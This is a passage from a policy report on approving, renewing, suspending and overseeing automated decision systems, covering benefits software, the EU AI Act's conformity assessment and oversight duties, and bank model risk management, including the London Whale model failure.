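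Suppliers change their models too. The same researchers left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An agency with approval for the older model would have been using an unapproved one without changing anything itself. The newer model might well be better overall but worse for self-employed claimants.

The 2023 text of Canada's directive, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, requires suppliers of proprietary software to deliver every released version to the department. The government also keeps the right to test those versions, for example in an audit or a court case. This works well for software that a department runs on its own computers. But suppliers of large language models often run the models on the suppliers' computers, so a department may have no copy to test. Its contract could instead fix the version for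 a set period and require the supplier to give notice before retiring it.

The department could use the notice period to run both versions on 100,000 stored claims. If the results differ on 0.5% of them, staff would need about 125 hours to read those 500 claims at 15 minutes each. The comparison shows which results have changed but misses any error that both versions make.

### Triggers for renewal and expiry dates

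Correcting a spelling mistake in a letter shouldn't require a new approval, so someone has to decide which changes do. EU law uses the term "substantial modification" for changes that require one. In Canada, departments must review, update and approve their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets no fixed interval but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, handle high volumes, operate in a fast-changing environment or are at Level III or IV.

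A new law doesn't necessarily change a system's functionality or scope, so a fault like the Australian one might not trigger a Canadian review. The directive also requires scheduled monitoring of whether a system's results comply with the program's legislation, and this monitoring is more likely to catch such a fault. The housing agency could state in the approval document that the approval lapses when Parliament amends the housing benefit statute. Other triggers could be a new model version, a new source of data, a new group of claimants, or a recheck that finds more errors than the official accepted.

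An expiry date covers changes that nobody thought to list. The system loses its approval unless somebody signs again, and that person can insist on a fresh sample of claims and a new comparison of the rules with the law. KEHA's deployment decision for employment statements has no expiry date, so the approval continues until somebody ends it.

The main objection is that renewal may become a formality, especially for an official who has dozens of systems to renew and no staff to do their work instead. People could also be left without rent money if an official overlooks a renewal date. The agency can reduce that risk by letting the software continue to make awards after its approval expires, while staff decide the cases it would refuse. Deciding those cases would take 313 reviewers at the housing agency, which gives the deputy director a good reason to renew on time.

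### Suspending or withdrawing a system

Someone also needs the power to stop a system before its approval expires. Natalie James, the head of Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, used such a power over the Targeted Compliance Framework. In the department's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*, she says that over the previous year she had taken several steps to pause decisions because of concerns that the system was not operating lawfully. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that the department also accepted the Ombudsman's recommendation not to resume cancelling payments until it had corrected the errors.

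During the pause, DEWR used one review to compare the IT system with the department's policy and business rules, and another to examine whether the decisions were lawful. The department needed both because software can exactly follow business rules that no longer match the statute. The technical review found an almost entirely automated system "plagued with defects", in the words of InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*.

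On 19 October 2026, James announced that the power to cancel payments would return a week later. The Antipoverty Centre and other groups objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* that the department had left important questions unanswered. They also doubted that the department and Services Australia could handle the extra phone calls. The department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in the year before the pause, so even a low error rate would affect many people. Restarting such a system calls for the same evidence as approving it the first time.

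Pausing penalties is relatively easy because people keep receiving their money. But if the housing agency switched off its software, about 192,000 claims would pile up every week. A workable power to suspend therefore needs a fallback, such as stopping only refusals or only decisions that use a suspect rule.

Withdrawing a new system is simpler while the older one still works. In July 2023, iTnews reported that the Australian government had written off a new calculation engine for Centrelink, Services Australia's benefits service, after spending A$191 million. By a month before the write-off, the engine had processed only 784 claims, and it took minutes to do what the existing system did in seconds. Few claimants had come to depend on it. Even a perfect record on 784 claims could not have ruled out an error rate of about 0.4%.

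### Returning appeals, complaints and overrides to the approving official

Between formal tests, much of the evidence about errors comes from appeals, complaints and overrides. An agency's lawyers may see the appeals, its call centre staff the complaints and its team managers the overrides, while the official who approves the system sees none of them.

Suppose 5% of the people the housing agency refuses each year appeal, and those refused because of the averaging appeal at the same rate. Of the 100,000 appeals, 2,500 are then about averaging. A tribunal member who hears one of them may take it for an isolated mistake. If the agency labels every appeal with the rule that decided the claim, the labels will show that it keeps losing appeals about the division by 52. The deputy director could receive these figures every quarter, along with complaints and overrides, and be required to correct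 the rule, suspend it or explain in writing why it should stay. One well-reasoned tribunal decision may be enough for a fixed rule, because the same rule applies to everyone, but the official needs the counts for a statistical model.

The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft requires the assistant deputy minister to record complaints and overrides, even at Levels III and IV, where someone more senior approves the system. The draft doesn't require anyone to send the records to those approvers, so they might never learn how the system has performed.

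An Australian audit found weaknesses at an earlier stage, in the monitoring itself. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 of its own AI models in production in May 2024. By August 2024, 74% of its models in production had no completed data ethics assessment. According to a summary by APO, an online policy library, the tax office's arrangements for monitoring, evaluation and reporting were only partly effective. InnovationAus' *ATO building AI models without specific governance policies* reports that the tax office was not adequately monitoring its 14 newest models, some of which automatically flag possible non-compliance for review. Without adequate monitoring, it would have had little reliable evidence to give the officials responsible for those models.

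The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations. The audit covers many uses of AI that don't decide anything about a taxpayer, such as drafting messages, so it is only indirect evidence about automated decisions. ANAO is examining such decisions more directly in *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, an audit of whether Services Australia has effective oversight of them and suitable checks on their quality. The auditors planned to accept evidence from the public until 26 July 2026.

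## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment and human verification duties

The EU's AI Act puts more of the checking before launch than Australia does, where auditors are examining systems that claimants already depend on. A "high-risk" system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. For most systems that public bodies use, the organisation that built the system does this check itself. The Act also requires human oversight, but software that identifies people at a distance is the only kind for which humans must confirm each result before anyone acts on it.

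### How a benefits model becomes high-risk

Suppose the housing agency replaces its fixed rules with a statistical model that it buys from a software company. The company trained the model on the agency's old decisions, which averaged income over the year. For each claim, the model estimates how likely the claimant is to qualify and recommends an award or a refusal. It recommends refusing the cleaner's claim. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the agency, which uses the system, is the deployer.

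Annex III of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI. The list covers the model because it is used to assess, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential benefits.

Some listed systems are exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, part of an online edition of the Act with a page for each article, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The exemption covers systems intended to do any of the following:

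- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The company's model is high-risk even if it only prepares an assessment for a case reviewer, who makes the decision. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and predicting from personal data whether someone qualifies for a benefit is profiling. A tool that only sorted uploaded files into payslips and tenancy agreements would be much more likely to qualify for the exemption.

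The company makes this judgement about its own product. If it decides that a listed system is exempt, it must record its reasons before launch, register the system in an EU database and give the reasons to a national authority on request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, shortened the registration form but kept these duties.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

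The housing agency's original software would probably fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* warns that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. Some rule-based software does, since the EU's 2026 list of technologies for outside assessors includes expert systems, but the division by 52 involves very little inference. The cleaner would then have none of the Act's high-risk protections, even though the old software refused her for the same reason as the new model.

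### Who carries out the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* divides conformity assessment between providers and notified bodies, which are testing organisations that national authorities have designated for the purpose.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Benefits, hiring, education and other listed uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applied official EU standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
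| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device | Whoever that law requires |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, acts as the notified body.

The company therefore checks its own benefits model. It verifies that its quality management meets the Act's rules, compares the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that it developed the model as the documentation describes. These requirements cover risk management, data, record keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security.

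If the model agrees with 98% of the agency's old decisions, the company can truthfully report that figure, and the Act sets no maximum error rate. The Act does set quality criteria for training data, so a careful company would ask whether the old decisions were right. But its engineers may not know enough housing law to answer, and the procedure doesn't require them to consult a housing lawyer.

### Who signs the declaration and what it asserts

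After the assessment, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under the European Commission's *Article 47*, the declaration must state that the system meets the high-risk requirements, and the company must keep the declaration for ten years and show it to national authorities on request.

The declaration identifies the system, the provider, the standards used and any notified body involved, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V*. It also gives the signatory's name and function and the organisation they signed for. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must state that it complies with EU data protection law.

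An investigator would therefore know whom to question first. But the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility" and, by drawing it up, takes on responsibility for compliance. A product manager who signs for the company does not take on the personal liability that a Finnish official does when approving a deployment decision.

By signing, the company asserts only that its model meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and accuracy. It does not assert that the model applies the housing benefit statute correctly, let alone that the refusal of the cleaner's claim is lawful.

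### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count. The company could state at the start that the model will keep learning from new claims within certain accuracy limits, and would then not need to reassess it after each update.

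The agency can also modify the model, for example by changing the score below which the model recommends a refusal. If the company's instructions allow the new setting, this is probably ordinary use. If they don't, and the model now recommends refusing far more people, the agency may have made a substantial modification. That would make the agency the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act, with all of a provider's duties. The agency would also become the provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.

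The 2026 amendments clarify that the original company in that situation must share technical documentation with the agency, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, even though it is no longer the provider of that particular system. These duties do not apply if the company clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An agency that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims could therefore have a provider's duties without having a right under this rule to the supplier's help.

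It is still unclear which changes to an AI system count as a substantial modification. In June 2026 the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces parts of the Act, was still preparing guidelines on this, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

A new statute does not by itself trigger a new assessment, so the model could keep applying outdated rules, as Australia's benefits system did.

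### The agency's assessment before first use

Before the agency first uses the model, it must assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe:

- how, for how long and how often the agency will use the model
- which groups the model is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
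- how staff will oversee it
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

This is probably the best opportunity under the Act to catch the averaging. Agency staff know the statute better than the company's engineers do, and they have to think about particular groups. Someone who lists seasonal workers as a group may well ask how the model treats their income.

The agency must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for a reply. The article does not require any particular official at the agency to approve the assessment, or set a level of risk at which the agency must give up the system. In Canada, by contrast, the deputy head or the Treasury Board must approve a system's operation if its impact score is high enough. The 2026 amendments to the EU Act let the agency reuse relevant parts of its data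 protection impact assessment.

Member states may be able to add their own approval requirement. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal article, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities can demand stricter scrutiny before launch. But the provider's duties are fully harmonised, which generally prevents states from adding to them. On this reading, a country could require a named official to approve the agency's use of the model but could not require an outside body to assess the provider's work.

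### Oversight has to be possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company to design the model so that people can effectively oversee it during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the model's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
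- stop the system

The article requires that people be able to do these things, but not that anyone look at each recommendation before it takes effect. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's own duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it can organise its staff as it likes when carrying out the measures the company specified.

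The agency could therefore let the model issue refusals by itself. Five officials would watch a dashboard of refusal rates, open files that look odd and stop the model if refusals suddenly rise. At 15 minutes a file, the five could read 32,000 files a year, or about 0.3% of the 10 million claims.

A regulator might not accept this. The Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and losing housing benefit is serious. The officials also can't reverse a wrong refusal that they never see. The regulator could ask for more staff or for review of doubtful claims, but the Act would not oblige it to insist on sign-off on each case. Article 22 of the GDPR applies separately and may still require a person to be involved in each decision.

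*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check such arrangements, from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the model has a stop button and that the overseers took a course. Someone has to use error seeding to find out whether the overseers catch errors. The expense is worthwhile for a system this large because training often fails to prevent automation bias.

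Detailed official guidance is still to come. The 2026 amendments require the European Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 14 and Article 26. The Commission promised separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Technical standards, which would give companies a detailed way to show compliance, are also late.

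Article 26 requires the agency to suspend use of the model and inform the company and the market surveillance authority if it has reason to think that the model presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The agency must also keep the model's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for benefit decisions, since a tribunal may need the log to find out why the agency refused a claim a year earlier.

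### Two people for each biometric match

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example with live facial recognition. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system.

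This requires two people to approve each individual match, and the benefit of the second check depends on whether they work independently. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only about four (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, 20 will get through, as with a single checker. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably share some mistakes, so the number will be between four and 20. A second check also loses some correct matches. If each checker independently rejects 5% of these, the pair will reject almost 10%.

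The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are some of the most likely users of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. Their mistakes can also lead to arrest or deportation. But a police force cannot exempt itself, because the law has to establish that the rule is disproportionate.

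Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, either in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need it when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Any decision with adverse legal effects must rest on something besides the match, but not necessarily on a check by a second person.

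A benefit refusal can harm someone as much as a mistaken match, but the Act requires two people to check a match and doesn't require anyone to check a refusal. One plausible reason is the number of cases. The facial recognition deployment in Ilford produced 12 alerts in a day, which two people could check easily. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every one of the 10 million housing claims, the agency would need 3,125 reviewers.

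### The claimant's right to an explanation

The agency must tell the cleaner that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. After it refuses her claim on the basis of the model's output, she can also ask for an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the agency must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the model's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

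Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right is not limited to solely automated decisions. The agency still owes the explanation even if a case reviewer signed the refusal.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If the cleaner learned that the model relied mainly on her yearly earnings, she could reply that she earns much less in winter. Learning only that an AI system had assisted the agency would not help her.

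The duty falls on the agency, but like the lender in the SCHUFA case, the agency may be unable to explain a score that another company's model produced. It can avoid this problem by requiring the company, as a condition of the purchase, to give reasons for each recommendation.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

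| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system whose design changes significantly after the relevant date above | Once it changes |
| Older system meant for public authorities, with an unchanged design | By 2 August 2030 |

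The transition rule in the last row gives agencies a reason to deploy systems early. If the housing agency starts using the model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it and the company have until August 2030 to comply. The model could decide more than 26 million claims in that time. An agency that waited until January 2028 would have to meet the requirements from the first claim. The rule also discourages improvements to the design, because a significant change ends the extra time.

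The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, but not the articles on assessment and declaration. *Article 47* on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the declaration. This probably has little practical effect, since a company can hardly be obliged to declare that it meets requirements that do not apply yet.

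### The dispute over self-assessment

In 2021, while the Act was still a proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued in a joint opinion that outside bodies should generally assess high-risk systems before launch. They pointed out that people did not yet fully understand the risks of AI.

Another reason for outside assessment is that a company loses sales if its own model fails the assessment. Its engineers may also overlook the same faults when checking the model that they overlooked when building it. Some requirements are also vague. For example, the Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a company that assesses itself initially decides what is appropriate.

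The Act's preamble defends self-assessment as the general rule, at least at first, because professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety and these systems carry different risks. An organisation that certifies medical devices may know nothing about housing claims. Agencies would also have to wait for useful systems if there were too few qualified assessors. The delays that led to the 2026 postponement support this point, since the EU said member states had been slow to set up arrangements for conformity assessment.

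An outside assessor that wants customers would also have a reason to be lenient, because a provider that needs a notified body may choose which one to use. The assessor might still miss the averaging, because it would check the model against the AI Act and not against the housing benefit statute.

The duties have not started, so nobody can yet say how well companies will assess their own systems. The Commission can require full or partial outside assessment for benefits models and other listed uses, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

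For benefits, a partial requirement seems best. An independent benefits lawyer could recheck a random sample of the refusals the model recommends in testing. If the averaging accounts for 50,000 of every 2 million refusals, a sample of 300 would contain seven or eight of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. At an hour per refusal, the check would take one person about two months.

### What the split does to answerability

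The company is accountable to the market surveillance authority for its declaration and the model's design. The agency is accountable to the same authority for how it uses the model, and to the cleaner for the decision.

The company and the agency can also blame each other. The company can say that the agency supplied the old decisions and knew the accuracy figure measured agreement with them. The agency can say that the company declared the model compliant and that agency staff followed the instructions. Both statements may be true, but neither justifies ending the cleaner's benefit because of what she earned in July.

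The Act makes it easier to establish who did what. The provider must keep technical documentation, and an equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain it through the market surveillance authority. The agency must give its overseers authority and support, which partly addresses Green's complaint that oversight rules let agencies blame junior staff. But no senior official at the agency has to sign an approval of the model. A parliamentary committee could easily end up questioning the overseers, although they did not choose the model and may have seen only a tiny share of its decisions.

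If the agency builds the model itself, it is both provider and deployer. The Act's definition of a provider includes a public authority that develops a system, or has a contractor develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. Someone must sign the declaration of conformity on the agency's behalf, and the agency cannot blame a supplier for its contents. But the agency also carries out the conformity assessment, writes the fundamental rights assessment and appoints the overseers, so the model can start deciding claims even if no one outside the agency has tested it.

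## Model approval in banks

Like an agency that builds its own benefits model, a bank that builds its own lending model does not need an outsider to test it before it affects people. But for more than a decade, American regulators have wanted staff who did not build an important model to check it before the bank relies on it. Banks call this procedure model risk management. It is one of the most developed forms of system approval in everyday use, and investigators have closely documented at least one failure.

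### Why banks approve the model

Suppose a large bank scores 20 million card accounts every month to set credit limits, which makes 240 million scores a year. If reviewing each score took 15 minutes, the bank would need 37,500 reviewers.

Even with unlimited staff, the bank would learn little from reading single scores. If the model gives a customer a 3% chance of default and she defaults, the score may still have been right. The bank can only check scores in bulk, by comparing them with the number of customers who default, which bankers call outcomes analysis. Of 10,000 customers with a score of 3%, about 300 should default. If they default independently of each other, the number will fall between about 267 and 333 in 95% of years, so if 400 default, something is probably wrong with the model. The check is less reliable in a recession, when many customers default together and the number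 will fall outside the range even if the model is good.

Outcomes analysis gives banks an advantage over the housing agency. A bank sees which borrowers repay, so it finds out about many of its errors without rechecking any files. The agency has no similar way to learn that it wrongly refused the cleaner. But the bank can't detect its wrongful refusals this way either, since it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

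### From inventory to retirement

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, shaped the modern procedure with their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, covers a model's life from design to retirement.

Suppose a lending team wants a new model to score applications for personal loans. The team enters it in the bank's inventory, a register of every model in development, in use or recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the names of the people who develop and validate it, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. The bank then assigns the model a risk tier, which determines how thoroughly the bank reviews it. A model used to decide €2 billion of lending gets a much more thorough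 review than one that predicts how much cash a branch needs.

Next the team writes a development file that someone unfamiliar with the model could follow. It covers the theory, the data, the alternatives the team considered and how the model behaves with extreme inputs. Under SR 11-7, the team also had to identify and justify any "data proxies", meaning data that stand in for what the bank wants to know. The housing agency used yearly earnings as a proxy for current earnings. Having to justify that choice in writing might have led one of its programmers to reread the statute.

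Independent validators then test the model and the file. They question the choice of variables, change the inputs slightly to see whether the scores jump, and compare the results with those of another model. They need the authority to take their findings to someone senior if the developers resist.

SR 11-7 let banks give control over model risk to individuals, committees or both. Many large banks use a committee with members from lending, risk, finance and technology, which can reject a model or approve it with conditions. For example, it might allow the model only for loans of up to €20,000 to existing customers, and give the team until June to replace a step in which someone copies data by hand. The regulators wanted banks to block a model with significant deficiencies, or allow it only under "very tight constraints", until the team had fixed the deficiencies.

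After launch, the bank monitors the model's accuracy and how often staff override it. SR 11-7 treated overrides as evidence about the model. If staff often override it, or if their overrides consistently improve on its results, it probably needs rebuilding. Polish job centres, by contrast, discouraged counsellors from changing the software's results.

The bank reviewed each model at least once a year under SR 11-7, and validated any material change before using it. A retired model stayed in the inventory for a time, which helps if a customer later disputes one of its decisions.

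### Effective challenge

The central idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and OCC defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depends on three things:

- incentives, which are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers and their pay rewards honest criticism
- competence, including knowledge of the business that uses the model
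- influence, which comes from rank, formal authority and support from senior managers

A validator can have two of these and still achieve nothing. For example, the head of lending may be able to ignore a report by an excellent analyst who has no stake in the model.

The regulators doubted that a model's users could provide this challenge. Users rarely object to results that benefit them. A trader, for example, has little reason to complain about a model that makes his positions look less risky. Users may also think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank.

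### The London Whale model

Less than a year after regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase had a portfolio that fitted this description. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Bruno Iksil traded the portfolio in London, and his positions were so large that other traders nicknamed him the "London Whale".

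The bank limited the office's risk partly through value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95% of days. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The office had already been developing a new model, which JPMorgan's internal validation team, the Model Review Group, approved at the end of January. The office's reported value at risk then fell from $132 million to $66 million. The face value of the contracts in the derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

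An internal JPMorgan task force reported in January 2013 that the developer of a value-at-risk model worked for the office whose risk it measured and had never built such a model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The validators knew this but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never finished doing. They also required little back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with past results. The task force found some evidence that the validators had hurried under pressure from the office.

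One spreadsheet contained a mistake much like the division by 52. It should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, every change came out half as large as it should have been. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force thought this had probably lowered the value at risk.

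The validators could have found the mistake by recalculating a few rows. They had identified the manual spreadsheets as a weakness and approved the model on the condition that the spreadsheets be automated. When the automation did not arrive, nobody enforced the condition by stopping the office from using the model.

It is harder to say how much of the loss a correct model would have prevented. A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers overlooked those breaches, and they might well have overlooked another if a correct model had revealed it.

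In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected its published figure for the office's average first-quarter value at risk from $67 million to $129 million. American and British regulators fined the bank about $1 billion in 2013. Ina Drew, who ran the office, left the bank, and the board halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for the year. American prosecutors charged two other employees with hiding losses but later dropped the charges. Regulators did not publicly penalise any individual for approving the model.

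### The American guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes the new version as shorter and based more on principles.

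| Subject | Guidance from 2011 | Guidance from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Simple arithmetic and fixed rules | Not expressly excluded | Excluded |
| Validators | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
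| Accountability | A "model owner" answers for use and performance | The bank identifies who is responsible for each key activity |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible, with listed duties | No detailed duties |

The agencies kept effective challenge, and now describe it in terms of expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. Validation still normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

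The new text mentions approval only in passing, in a sentence about monitoring a model before and after the bank approves it. It does not specify who should approve a model, what evidence that person needs or when an approval should lapse. Banks can choose whether to keep their committees. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

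There is a reasonable case for the change. According to Orrick, the industry and the OCC thought that examiners and banks, especially small banks, were applying the old text more rigidly than intended. A bank that revalidates a trivial model every year has less time for an important one. But banks might now check computer code less. Orrick lists code checking among the subjects the agencies no longer discuss in detail, and a code check was the most likely way to catch the wrong division in the London Whale model. The agencies say that organisational structure matters less than a rigorous review. This is true but incomplete, because a validator who reports to the head of trading will find it harder to be rigorous.

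The 2026 guidance would not cover the housing agency's original software, because the division by 52 is simple arithmetic in a system of fixed rules.

### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies also excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these from their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. The gap matters because the OCC expects that banks may increasingly use such systems for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

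In April the agencies announced that they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Such a request imposes no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) points out, but helps regulators decide whether to make any. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published in July, still described the request as planned.

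Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September a body representing state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining AI. On 4 November the OCC issued its examiners a framework titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence.

The framework grades a system mainly by how it can affect people and money. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how a bank may identify accountable executives and give someone the authority to approve a system at important stages of its life. The bank may also choose between "human-in-the-loop"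 control, where someone approves an output before the bank uses it (case sign-off), and "human-on-the-loop" control, where someone watches the system and can step in. The choice may depend on the consequences of an error, whether the bank can reverse it, and the volume of outputs.

The OCC does not expect banks to follow the framework or assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC used AI to help prepare the document. A footnote states that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content, but does not name the person. The chief national bank examiner, James M. Gallagher, did sign the bulletin that introduced the document.

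### A named manager in Britain

The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 has been in force since 17 May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Each bank must identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for its model risk management. Regulators already have to approve this person before he or she takes the job, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. SS1/23 also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based software that has a material effect on decisions, which the American guidance leaves out.

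To penalise a manager for a model's failure under the "duty of responsibility" in British financial law, the regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A 2013 law would instead have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016 before it took effect.

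In practice, a manager needs records to defend herself, showing that the inventory was complete, that validators had enough staff and could reject models, and that someone followed up on every overdue condition. If the London Whale model had come under these rules, the regulator could have asked the manager responsible why the office was still copying data by hand in April. She could have been at fault for that even if she did not know about the division error in the model.

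In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, used a related rule to fine TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, many could not reach their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The platform was not a model in the sense of SS1/23, but the case shows that a manager cannot safely rely on someone else's statement that a system is ready to launch.

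Canada's banking regulator has taken a broader approach in its guideline E-23, finalised in September 2025 and effective from 1 May 2027. E-23 covers insurers as well as banks, and expressly includes AI and machine learning. Canadian banks will therefore have model risk guidance for the generative systems that the American agencies left out.

### Committees and answerability

Approval by committee can create the problem of many hands. Suppose a committee of nine approves the personal loan model and it goes badly wrong. Each member can say they relied on the validators, the validators can say they reported the weakness, and the lending team can say the committee let the model go ahead.

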